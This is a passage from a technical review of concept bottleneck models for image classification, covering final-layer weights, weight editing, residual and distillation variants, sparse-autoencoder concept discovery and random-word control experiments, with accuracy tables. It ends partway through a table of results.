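Every weight is then positive and the weights for a class add up to 1, so a class total is a weighted average of the image's similarities to the concepts, much like Menon and Vondrick's zero-shot average but with learned weights. This follows the paper's description of the softmax, but its printed formula sums over classes, which would make the weights for each concept add up to 1 instead. Either way, no weight is exactly zero, so with 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every class total has 50,000 terms.

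In LaBo, Yang and colleagues also give each concept a higher starting value for the class GPT-3 wrote it for than for the other classes. Suppose there are two classes with three concepts each, and the starting values are 1 for a class's own concepts and 0 for the rest. After the softmax, each of the class's own concepts has a weight of 0.24 and each of the others has 0.09. Training then adjusts these weights.

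These starting weights help accuracy most when there are few training images. LaBo loses its lead over an ordinary linear classifier by four images per class (72.08% against 72.33%). Even with all the training images, the starting weights affect which concepts end up with the highest weights. In the crowdworkers' ratings, the share of a class's photographs that matched its top-weighted phrases fell from 24.0% to 14.1% when the weights started at random. The classifier can evidently recognise a class through phrases written for other classes, and training alone does little to prevent this.

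### Reading a decision

To explain one prediction, Oikarinen and colleagues rank the concepts by the absolute value of their contributions (score times weight). To explain a class in general, they plot the largest weights for that class. In their ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a high weight for both oranges and lemons, and colour concepts distinguish the two. In their Places365 model, snow and ice count towards the class "mountain snowy", while "lava" and "crater" count towards "mountain".

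Negative weights and scores are harder to interpret. Suppose "furry" has a weight of −0.5 for goldfinch and a photograph scores −1.2 on it. The contribution is +0.6, and the explanation lists "NOT furry" as evidence for a goldfinch. This is true but unhelpful, because every other bird lacks fur too. If "furry" has the same weight for cardinal, it adds 0.6 to both totals and doesn't affect the choice between goldfinch and cardinal.

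The fur score of −1.2 means only that the photograph scored below the training average, not that the model found fur to be absent. In a dataset of birds, no image shows fur, but standardising the scores still makes some positive and others negative.

The notation is also confusing because "NOT" has two meanings. It marks a negative weight in Oikarinen and colleagues' diagrams of class weights, as in "NOT a tail" for automobiles, but a negative score in their explanations of single decisions. When they asked crowdworkers to compare explanations, they avoided confusion by showing only concepts with positive scores and positive weights. This makes the explanations easier to read but leaves out part of the calculation. LaBo uses no negative weights, so the presence of a feature can never count directly against a class.

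### Editing the weights

A user who sees a bad weight can change it without retraining. Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their ImageNet model's mistakes into four kinds: ambiguous or wrong labels, missing concepts, wrong concept scores, and wrong final-layer weights. Editing weights is meant for the last kind, where the concept scores look right but the predicted class is wrong.

For example, the model classified a photograph of a hamper as a shopping basket. Its highest-scoring concepts included "a basket", "made of rope or string" and "a fishing net". Hampers are more often woven, so Oikarinen and colleagues chose "made of rope or string", raised its weight for hamper and lowered it for shopping basket by the same amount, Δw. If the wrong class leads by Δa, the image's score for the concept is s, and the right class should win by a margin m, then

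Δw = (Δa + m) / (2s).

The denominator includes a factor of 2 because the edit changes both totals. For example, if shopping basket leads hamper by 0.6, the score is 2.0 and the margin is 0.2, then Δw is 0.2. The edit raises the hamper total by 0.4 and lowers the shopping basket total by the same amount, so hamper now leads by 0.2.

The edit also affects every other photograph that scores high or low on the same concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking it on validation images. They made five such edits, including one that used "a green color" to tell grasshoppers from crickets. Together they changed ten weights, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Oikarinen and colleagues report a gain of 4.2 points for the ten classes involved. They seem to have picked these edits for their effect on the same validation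 images, so the gain on new photographs could be smaller.

Removing a concept can help more when the training images are misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on ten tasks in which every training image of one class also contained something irrelevant, such as a dog in every image of a table, and tested them on images without it. Setting the weight of "dog" for the table class to zero, and making equivalent edits in the other tasks, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also scaling up the class's remaining positive weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Retraining reached 85.9% but required images from the test setting, which the edits did not.

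People can also find such concepts without knowing what is wrong. In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten highest-weighted concepts for the affected class and chose which to delete, taking about 34 seconds per model. Their deletions raised average accuracy on that class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

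### Accuracy against the backbone

Label-free CBM's original 2023 results show how much the concepts and the sparsity each reduce accuracy. "Backbone" here means an ordinary classifier that uses the backbone's features directly.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Backbone, sparse final layer | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
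| Label-free CBM, dense | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |

On ImageNet, the finished model's accuracy is 4.2 points below its backbone's. About half of that loss comes from adding the concepts and the other half from making the weights sparse. On Places365, almost all of the loss comes from sparsity.

With a sparse final layer, classifiers were more accurate using the concepts than using the backbone's own features on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, but not on CUB or ImageNet. This is probably because the CUB and ImageNet backbones had been trained on those datasets' classes, so a few of their features were enough to separate the classes. The other backbones had been trained on different data.

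Newer results fit this explanation. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with about 30 nonzero weights per class and CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, which was not trained on any of these class lists. Their method, Flexible CBM, uses a second network to generate the weights.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
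| Backbone | 98.02 | 86.99 | 85.22 | 55.66 | 84.11 |
| Backbone, sparse final layer | 96.61 | 80.28 | 72.07 | 44.90 | 72.96 |
| Label-free CBM | 97.18 | 81.98 | 75.44 | 50.51 | 79.70 |
| Flexible CBM | 97.21 | 83.63 | 80.52 | 51.39 | 80.62 |

Both bottlenecks now beat the sparse backbone on every dataset, but they remain at least three points below the unrestricted backbone on all except CIFAR-10.

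The gap nearly disappears if the weights can be dense. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, make the scores sparse instead. They approximate each CLIP image vector as a sum of a few concept vectors, Σ sⱼcⱼ, discard the remainder, and train a linear classifier V on the approximation. The total for a class is then Σ sⱼ(V · cⱼ), so sⱼ is the concept score and V · cⱼ is its weight. Each image has only a few nonzero scores, but a class may have a nonzero weight for every concept. With ViT-L/14, this model reached 84.48% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.90% for an ordinary linear classifier. Over eleven datasets it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the ordinary classifier and 85.72% for LaBo. These figures are weak evidence that the concept names mean anything, since random words can also give high accuracy.

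### A path around the concepts

A direct way to recover lost accuracy is to let some information bypass the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train a normal bottleneck and freeze it. They then add a second linear layer R, the residual, which uses the backbone's features f(x):

class totals = W g(x) + b + R f(x).

The residual learns to correct the bottleneck's errors. Adding it to a bottleneck with ConceptNet concepts scored by CLIP raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the original classifier's 70.1%. This is unsurprising because the residual has access to everything the original classifier used. Yang and colleagues object that the hybrid is in effect an ensemble of a bottleneck and an ordinary classifier.

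The explanation looks the same as before because the concept weights haven't changed, but it now leaves out part of the decision. In the earlier example of a cardinal photographed among yellow leaves, setting "yellow belly" to zero corrected the answer by changing the totals to −0.7 for goldfinch and 1.4 for cardinal. If a residual adds 2.5 to goldfinch and nothing to cardinal, the totals even after the same correction are 1.8 and 1.4, and the model still answers goldfinch. The leaves may also be influencing the residual, which has no named score for the user to correct.

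Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual mostly kept the bottleneck's correct predictions and changed wrong ones, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The residual also made some edits less effective. In the experiment with tables and dogs, deleting the misleading concept and rescaling the rest raised the hybrid's accuracy only from 65.7% to 71.3%, while the pure bottleneck reached 75.0% after the same edit. When people chose which concepts to delete, the two kinds of model gained about equally.

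Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to make the residual respond to corrections in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Their model uses a multivariate Gaussian to learn how concepts and residual variables vary together, so when a user corrects a concept, it updates the residual to match. With one concept and one residual variable, the residual changes by the correction multiplied by the ratio of their covariance to the concept's variance. If that ratio is 0.5, lowering the concept by 2 lowers the residual by 1. An additional training loss penalises wrong class predictions after all the concepts have been corrected. Marcou and colleagues report higher accuracy than competing models when many concepts are missing, while corrections still work. However, training requires human concept labels, so the method isn't label-free yet.

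### Turning the residual into concepts

Another approach treats the residual as a sign that the list is incomplete. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a few unnamed vectors to the concept list and then replace them with named concepts:

1. Train the final layer on the existing concepts, and train the unnamed vectors to improve on its predictions.
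2. Remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector that starts near the average of the existing concepts.
3. Train the new vector to improve classification while staying close to words on a large candidate list.
4. Repeat until no unnamed vectors are left.

On fruit images, this process added "rough", which helped separate hawthorns from peaches. On animal images, it added "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Average accuracy across CUB and five subsets of the attribute dataset LAD rose from 58.12% to 70.09%, compared with 77.14% for an ordinary linear classifier. Unlike the hybrid model, the resulting model predicts classes only through named concepts.

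The new names are only approximate. The training loss rewards a high average similarity to the five nearest candidate words, so a vector can end up between several words without matching any of them. Nectar is also rarely visible in a photograph, so the vector named "nectar" may have responded to flowers. The method also needs a suitable candidate list. On CUB it gained only 2.6 points and remained almost ten points below the ordinary classifier. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is difficult to build for fine-grained classes and that finding concepts one at a time is slow.

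### Learning from an ordinary classifier

Distillation changes how the final layer is trained but adds no new path. Tapli and colleagues first train an ordinary linear classifier, the teacher, on the backbone's features. The bottleneck's final layer is then trained to minimize the usual classification loss plus an elastic-net penalty and a penalty for differing from the teacher's outputs.

The teacher's outputs carry more information than the labels. A photograph's label gives only the correct class, such as goldfinch, whereas the teacher might give scores of 4 for goldfinch, 2 for warbler and 0 for crow. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Distillation usually divides the scores by a "temperature" before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes the resemblance to a warbler easier to learn from.

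On the 100-class version of ImageNet, distillation raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.30%. On Places365, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.33%.

Changing the pretrained models made a larger difference. With the same ResNet backbone, using SigLIP instead of SAIL, another vision-language model, for the concept scores raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 85.56% to 90.12%. Also switching to a newer backbone, Perception Encoder, raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the ordinary classifier.

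Distillation is easier to defend than a residual because every decision still depends only on the named concept scores. But it trains the final layer to copy a classifier that never used the concepts, and the layer can do this by using class information that has leaked into the scores. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be checked for this use of leaked information.

### Changing the list after training

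The usual final layer learns separate weights for each concept, so replacing the concept list requires retraining it. Flexible CBM instead uses a small network that takes a concept's CLIP text vector and outputs one weight per class. This network can compute weights for a new concept from its text vector alone, and its size doesn't depend on the number of concepts.

Du and colleagues make these weights sparse with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every weight and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining weights add up to a learned number τ. For weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and τ = 1, the threshold is 0.25 and the results are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. For τ = 0.2, only the first weight stays above zero. A lower τ therefore keeps fewer concepts, although the paper's text states the opposite. As in LaBo, no weight is negative.

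Du and colleagues tested the method by replacing the entire GPT-3 concept list with one written by DeepSeek-V3, a newer language model, without further training. With ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 97.21% to 94.89% on CIFAR-10, from 80.62% to 51.70% on ImageNet, and from 80.52% to 23.06% on CUB. A list from GPT-4o gave similar results. They report that the model adapts after one more pass through the training images, but they advise caution with fine-grained or specialised classes.

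The collapse on birds is understandable, because the network has to infer from a new plumage phrase's text vector which of 200 species the phrase fits, and CLIP's text encoder may not contain that information. For now, Flexible CBM makes it easier to update a concept list, but a completely new list still needs some retraining.

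## Discovering concepts in CLIP first and naming them afterwards

A concept list written in advance may include things that the backbone cannot detect. To avoid this, several methods first find directions in CLIP's vector space that recur across many images, then look for words to describe them. The resulting classifiers can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but the usual naming step assigns a word to every direction, even those with no clear meaning.

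### Finding the directions

The entries of a CLIP image vector are hard to interpret, partly because one entry can respond to several unrelated things. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the autoencoder replaces 1,024 entries with 8,192 units, so each unit can be more specialised.

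The autoencoder processes an image vector a in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies a by a learned matrix, which gives one number per unit.
2. A function called ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The remaining values z₁, z₂, … are the units' activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each activation by that unit's dictionary vector p and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction â = Σ z_c p_c.

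Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σ z_c.

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original vector. The second pushes activations to zero, as the absolute-value penalty does for weights in a sparse final layer. Neither term rewards units that people can understand. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on earlier findings that the units of sparse autoencoders trained on language models are often interpretable.

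They trained the autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. Training needs neither the captions nor class labels, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input. To choose among several autoencoders, they compared zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet using the reconstructed vectors. For ResNet-50, they chose the smallest of the five values of λ they tried. Larger values would have left fewer units active per image but made the reconstructions worse.

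### Naming a direction by its nearest word

If only one unit is active, the reconstruction is a multiple of that unit's dictionary vector. The dictionary vector is therefore what the unit adds to an image, and CLIP's training puts images close to texts that describe them. Rao and colleagues encode the 20,000 most common English words with CLIP's text encoder and give each unit the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector. (Their printed formula has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word, but the text makes clear that they mean the closest.)

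In an invented three-dimensional example, the vocabulary has three words: "striped" at (1, 0, 0), "animal" at (0, 1, 0) and "zebra" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). All three have a third coordinate of zero.

| Dictionary vector | striped | animal | zebra | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.78 | striped |
| B: (0.1, 0.2, 0.97) | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.22** | zebra |

Unit A gets a sensible name. Unit B points almost entirely in the third dimension but is still named "zebra", because some word is always nearest. A reader who sees only the names cannot tell that unit B's match is much weaker. If "striped" were missing from the vocabulary, unit A would also be named "zebra", and the explanation for a striped shirt would include "zebra".

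Rao and colleagues found real cases like this. Two of their units shared a name for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name. When they instead removed the shared word from the vocabulary, the new names were "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A larger vocabulary would therefore fix some names, but not those of units like B.

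### Classifying with the discovered concepts

The last step is to train a linear classifier on the units' activations, using class labels and an optional penalty on the size of its weights. Each dataset gets its own classifier but uses the same autoencoder and names. In the table, "ordinary classifier" means a linear classifier on CLIP's own features.

| Encoder | Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
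|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classifier | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| | Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| | Label-free CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
| | LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary classifier | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| | Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| | Label-free CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| | LaBo | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |

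Discover-then-Name stays within three percentage points of the ordinary classifier's accuracy in every test and usually beats the methods that start from a concept list. But the comparison with Label-free CBM is uneven, because that method limits each class to about 30 concepts, while Rao and colleagues chose Discover-then-Name's settings for the best validation accuracy and included the option of no weight penalty. They report that models using far fewer concepts per decision lose only a little accuracy.

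High accuracy is unsurprising here because the autoencoder learns to preserve the information in CLIP's vectors. The classifier never uses the names, so renaming every unit at random would leave all the accuracies in the table unchanged. The names therefore need to be tested separately.

### How well the names fit

Rao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 of the 8,192 units. Five came from the 2,000 units whose dictionary vectors best matched their names, five from the 2,000 worst matches, and five from the rest. For each unit, participants saw its name and the twelve photographs that activated it most, four each from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the photographs shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described that concept. For comparison, the survey included nine of CLIP's original units, named with CLIP-Dissect.

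The autoencoder's units scored clearly higher than CLIP's original ones on both questions. Ratings also fell as the cosine similarity between a unit's vector and its assigned word decreased. Photographs for the worst-matched units often had nothing obvious in common, while some units had a consistent concept but the wrong name. A low cosine similarity could therefore serve as a warning, and showing it beside each name would be more honest than showing the name alone.

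The survey had only 22 responses, collected internally, and covered just the photographs that activated each unit most. Most of the activations a classifier uses are weaker, and a unit that responds strongly to sleeping animals may respond weakly to many other things.

A second check used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs that people had labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues chose the units' names from these attributes, merged units that received the same name, and used labelled images to set a threshold for each attribute. The Jaccard similarity between the model's attributes and the human labels was 18.3%, equivalent to about 31% of attributes matching if both lists were the same length. Using CLIP to compare each photograph directly with the attribute names gave 22.0%, so the discovered units were slightly less accurate.

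The names were good enough to help choose which concepts a classifier should keep. In the Waterbirds dataset, every training photograph shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water, but the test set also has the reverse. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts per class. For waterbirds, these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Keeping only the concepts named after birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Keeping only the other concepts lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. But one of the five concepts for land birds was named "clic", which doesn't indicate what it detects.

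Other names describe something related to the image instead of something in it. The concepts behind the class "glacier" included "alps" and "everest", and a corroded surface in a junkyard activated the unit named "toaster". Rao and colleagues see the place names as a sign that the model classifies a scene by what it resembles. They also warn that a unit may respond to things that usually accompany its concept. For example, "plane" was active for a photograph of an airport terminal.

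### Using words as the dictionary

Another way to avoid wrong names is to build the dictionary from words in the first place. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of a huge web dataset, after removing near-duplicates. If the columns of C are the vectors for these words and z is an image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

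‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This resembles the autoencoder's loss, but the dictionary is fixed, so only the weights for one image are unknown. Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 nonzero weights. They rule out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

A concept's weight in such a sum can differ from its similarity score. In an invented example, "yellow" and "golden" have a cosine of 0.8, and a photograph has a cosine of 0.9 with "yellow" and 0.75 with "golden". A bottleneck based on similarity gives both words high scores. With λ = 0.25, SpLiCE gives "yellow" a weight of 0.65 and "golden" a weight of 0, because "yellow" already accounts for nearly everything "golden" could add. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but a zero weight does not mean the concept is absent from the photograph.

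The method assumes that CLIP represents an image roughly as the sum of its contents. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reconstruct the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The best weights were close to one half each, and the reconstructed vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the real one. Addition is a fair approximation, but it misses part of what CLIP computes.

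### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between two random images or two random captions, but close to zero between a random image and a random caption. Sums of word vectors with positive weights cannot easily reach the image region, so SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescales the results to length 1. Without this step, zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse.

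The gap can also distort the names that Discover-then-Name assigns. Suppose a dictionary vector is m + p′, where m is a fraction of the average image vector and p′ is what distinguishes the unit. Its dot product with a word vector t is m · t + p′ · t. The first term doesn't depend on p′ and is largest for the words closest to the average image. When p′ matches no word well, this term can determine the name.

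### What the word sums capture

On four image datasets, SpLiCE with 20 to 35 concepts per image had a zero-shot accuracy of 66% to 96%, 0 to 9 points below plain CLIP. However, its vocabulary does not exclude class names. For ImageNet, Bhalla and colleagues noticed that many species, such as the red-breasted merganser, are hard to describe in one or two words, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. Some of SpLiCE's accuracy on other datasets therefore probably comes from finding the class name among its 15,000 entries.

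Vectors reconstructed from real words were often no closer to CLIP's originals than vectors rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions, but they did much better at zero-shot classification. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning of an image and leave out irrelevant details such as lighting. That fits the results, but the omitted part could also include visual features that have no common name, which a classifier trained on the full vectors could use.

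SpLiCE is useful for exploring a dataset. It ranked "swimwear" and "bra" among the top ten concepts for the CIFAR-100 class "woman", and a manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, it highlighted "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs contained purple flowers. But "doll" was one of the top seven concepts for "kimono", although every photograph in that class showed a real person. CLIP can associate a word with the wrong images even though the words in SpLiCE's dictionary are correct by construction.

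In a user study, participants rated explanations of twenty correctly classified ImageNet photographs and found SpLiCE's concepts more informative and more relevant to the image than Label-free CBM's. These ratings do not measure whether the explanations are faithful.

### Describing concepts with a multimodal model

A single common word cannot express "yellow beak with a coloured tip". Gong and colleagues, whose method PCBM-ReD makes concept scores by splitting image vectors into text vectors, obtain longer names by having language models study the images:

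1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the dataset's own training images.
2. For each unit, have Llama 3.2, a model that accepts images, describe the 20 photographs that activate it most without naming the class.
3. Have DeepSeek-V3 summarise the descriptions into ten candidate concepts.
4. Have DeepSeek-V3 rate each candidate from 1 to 10 for being visible and useful for the task, with low ratings for backgrounds, and keep those above 6.
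5. Repeatedly add the concept whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors.

After naming the concepts, PCBM-ReD no longer uses the autoencoder. It computes each concept score from the text vector of the phrase, not from the autoencoder unit the phrase was meant to describe. If Llama misdescribes a unit, the phrase defines a different concept instead of mislabeling the original one. The scores depend on how well CLIP matches the phrase to images, as they do in methods that start from a list. The discovery step mainly supplies a list based on the images themselves.

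Gong and colleagues call the decomposition sparse, but they searched for the best number of nonzero scores per image between 650 and the length of the whole list. The CLIP encoder they used, ViT-L/14, produces vectors with 768 entries, and 650 or more independent phrases can reproduce most of such a vector whatever the phrases mean. This probably explains why the method's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89%, almost the same as CLIP's 72.90%. With so many nonzero scores, the top three concepts in an explanation are also only a small part of the calculation. Shorter lists could work, because average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CUB birds had nearly levelled off at 300 concepts.

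In a survey of 39 volunteers, PCBM-ReD's explanations scored higher overall than LaBo's on whether they were visible, described the image and were clearly linked to the class, but they scored lower on food. Gong and colleagues suspect this is because a dish is hard to describe without naming it, whereas a language model given the name can list the ingredients. Some published explanations are also wrong or vague. The top concepts for a Tibetan terrier included "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which was also a top concept for a cockerel.

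Training on the dataset's own images seems to help distinguish similar classes. Rao and colleagues found no detailed concepts, such as the body parts of birds, among their units. They attribute this to the size and nature of CC3M. With ResNet-50 features, Gong and colleagues measured 68.38% accuracy on CUB for Discover-then-Name, 72.01% for PCBM-ReD and 72.14% for an ordinary classifier. The dense decomposition may account for part of the difference.

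### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Any one task needs only a fraction of the thousands of discovered units. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, describes a way to select them. The method starts with 8,192 units from an autoencoder trained on patches of web images, usually fine-tuned for the task. A unit's score for a photograph is its highest activation on any patch. An ordinary classifier on the same backbone acts as the teacher, and the bottleneck, or student, grows by one concept per round:

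1. Fit the teacher's class scores as closely as possible using the concepts selected so far. The part left unexplained is the residual R.
2. Take the photographs with the largest residuals and find the patches that influence the teacher but not the student.
3. Shortlist the units that are most active on those patches.
4. Add the unit whose scores c best match the residual, as measured by ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, and retrain the student.

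The rounds stop when the student is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

Suppose the residuals for one class on four photographs are 2, 1, 0 and 0. A unit with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets 3/√2 ≈ 2.1, while a unit that scores 1 on all four gets 3/2 = 1.5. Dividing by the length of c favours the unit that is active only where the student falls short.

Retraining with nested dropout then teaches the classifier to do as much as it can with the concepts early in the list. Each training step keeps a random number of concepts from the start of the list and sets the rest to zero. With 34 concepts, the first is used in every step and the last in only one step out of 34 on average. For a new photograph, the classifier can add concepts in order and stop once it is confident enough. It passed 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla with two active concepts, but needed 14 to reach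 95% on a harder photograph of a polar bear.

The next table compares the full method with a version that adds units at random. "Gap" is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Gap | Concepts, random | Gap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
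| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On every dataset except skin lesions, randomly chosen units come within 0.6 points of the full method. Careful selection mostly makes the list shorter. The selected units also respond to more consistent image patches, averaging 0.36 on an automatic consistency measure, compared with 0.27 for random units.

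Some of the selected concepts may be little more than class detectors. On the last four datasets in the table, the method began with one class-specific unit for each class, which could account for up to 102 of the 166 flower concepts. Fine-tuning also trains the autoencoder to preserve the teacher's predictions. This helped most on skin lesions, where the gap without it was −12.4 points, but it can favour units that encode the class directly. A student that matches its teacher will also copy the teacher's mistakes, such as recognising an object by its background.

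### Testing names by experiment

A short list makes a more careful naming method practical. *AnyBottle* uses MAIA, an automated agent that runs experiments on a unit before describing it. For example, it can generate or edit images to test whether a unit responds to an object's colour or its shape. This would be impractical for 8,192 units but not for a few dozen. The names are much more specific than single words. One is "erect pointed animal ear at top of head".

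The names can also be too specific. On Imagenette, MAIA named one unit after a petrol station's fuel nozzle, but several of the photographs that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The unit responded consistently to something like a mechanical handle, which is broader than the name MAIA gave it. *AnyBottle* recommends that people review the names before anyone relies on them, and lists verifying MAIA's names as an open problem.

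Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, cite evidence that dictionaries of random directions can score about as well as trained ones on automatic tests of interpretability. Automatic scores alone may therefore not be enough to judge concept names, and any test of names also needs to be run on random directions for comparison.

### Do discovered concepts match human ones?

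Rocchi and colleagues compare discovered directions with those of a supervised bottleneck. They start from the set of all vectors that a dictionary can produce with nonnegative weights, which they call its concept cone:

{ Σ αᵢ dᵢ : every αᵢ ≥ 0 }.

If the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), its cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. A human concept at (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) lies outside. Rocchi and colleagues measure coverage, which is how much of the human concepts' directions the discovered cone can reproduce.

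Coverage alone was misleading. On CUB with a ResNet-50 backbone, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.25, while an untrained one with random weights had 0.65. Random directions spread out widely, so their cone contains more of the space. Another measure was how well the activations of all the units together could predict the human concept scores. The trained autoencoder explained 96% of the variation and the random one 85%. Even meaningless units therefore keep most of the information about human concepts, and a linear classifier can recover it.

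Matching individual concepts was much harder. Rocchi and colleagues paired each discovered unit with the human concept it most resembled, then compared the 20 most active units with the 20 most active human concepts for each photograph. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained autoencoder scored 0.09 and the random one 0.06. These experiments did not use CLIP. The human concepts also cover only part of what a network can represent, so a low score does not mean the discovered units are meaningless. But a concept such as "yellow belly" may be spread over many units, which would leave a user with no single concept score to check or correct.

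This is a disadvantage when someone already knows which concepts a model should use. A dermatologist can add "blue whitish veil" to a written list or collect examples of it, but cannot make an autoencoder devote a unit to it. Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem. In Rocchi and colleagues' tests, they covered more of the human concepts, but their individual units matched those concepts slightly less well. Small changes in the sparsity setting, dictionary size or random starting weights can also produce a very different dictionary with a similar reconstruction error. A unit that a user relies on may therefore disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder.

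## Replacing the concepts with random words in a trained bottleneck

A trained bottleneck can often classify images about as well with random words as with real concepts. WaffleCLIP's random strings had already performed nearly as well as GPT-3's descriptors in zero-shot classification, but every class received the same strings, and most of the gain came from averaging. A trained final layer learns a separate weight for each word and class, so it can tell the classes apart using only the scores of random words. With enough random words, those scores contain nearly all the information in the backbone's features.

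### How to run the control

The random-word control replaces the concept list and changes nothing else:

1. Train the bottleneck on the real concepts and measure its accuracy.
2. Swap the list for an equal number of random words or strings, and score the images on them with the same vision-language model.
3. Retrain the concept layer (if the method has one) and the final layer with the same settings.
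4. Repeat with several random lists, since a single draw may be lucky.
5. Compare both kinds of list with an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone.

A milder version of this test uses real words from a subject unrelated to the images, whose meanings the text encoder can still represent. A harsher version uses no words and fills the concept layer with random numbers. If the classifier is as accurate with random numbers as with the real concepts, it didn't need even the text encoder to reach that accuracy.

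The comparison is fair only if both lists have the same length and both final layers may use the same number of nonzero weights. The results below show that changing either number can turn equal performance into a large gap.

### Random words on eight datasets

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran the control with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, whose vectors have 512 entries. They used the cosine similarities as concept scores and trained a linear layer on them with no limit on the number of nonzero weights. Each random phrase had one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary.

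| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Flowers | 3.33 | 28.92 | 90.20 | 90.78 |
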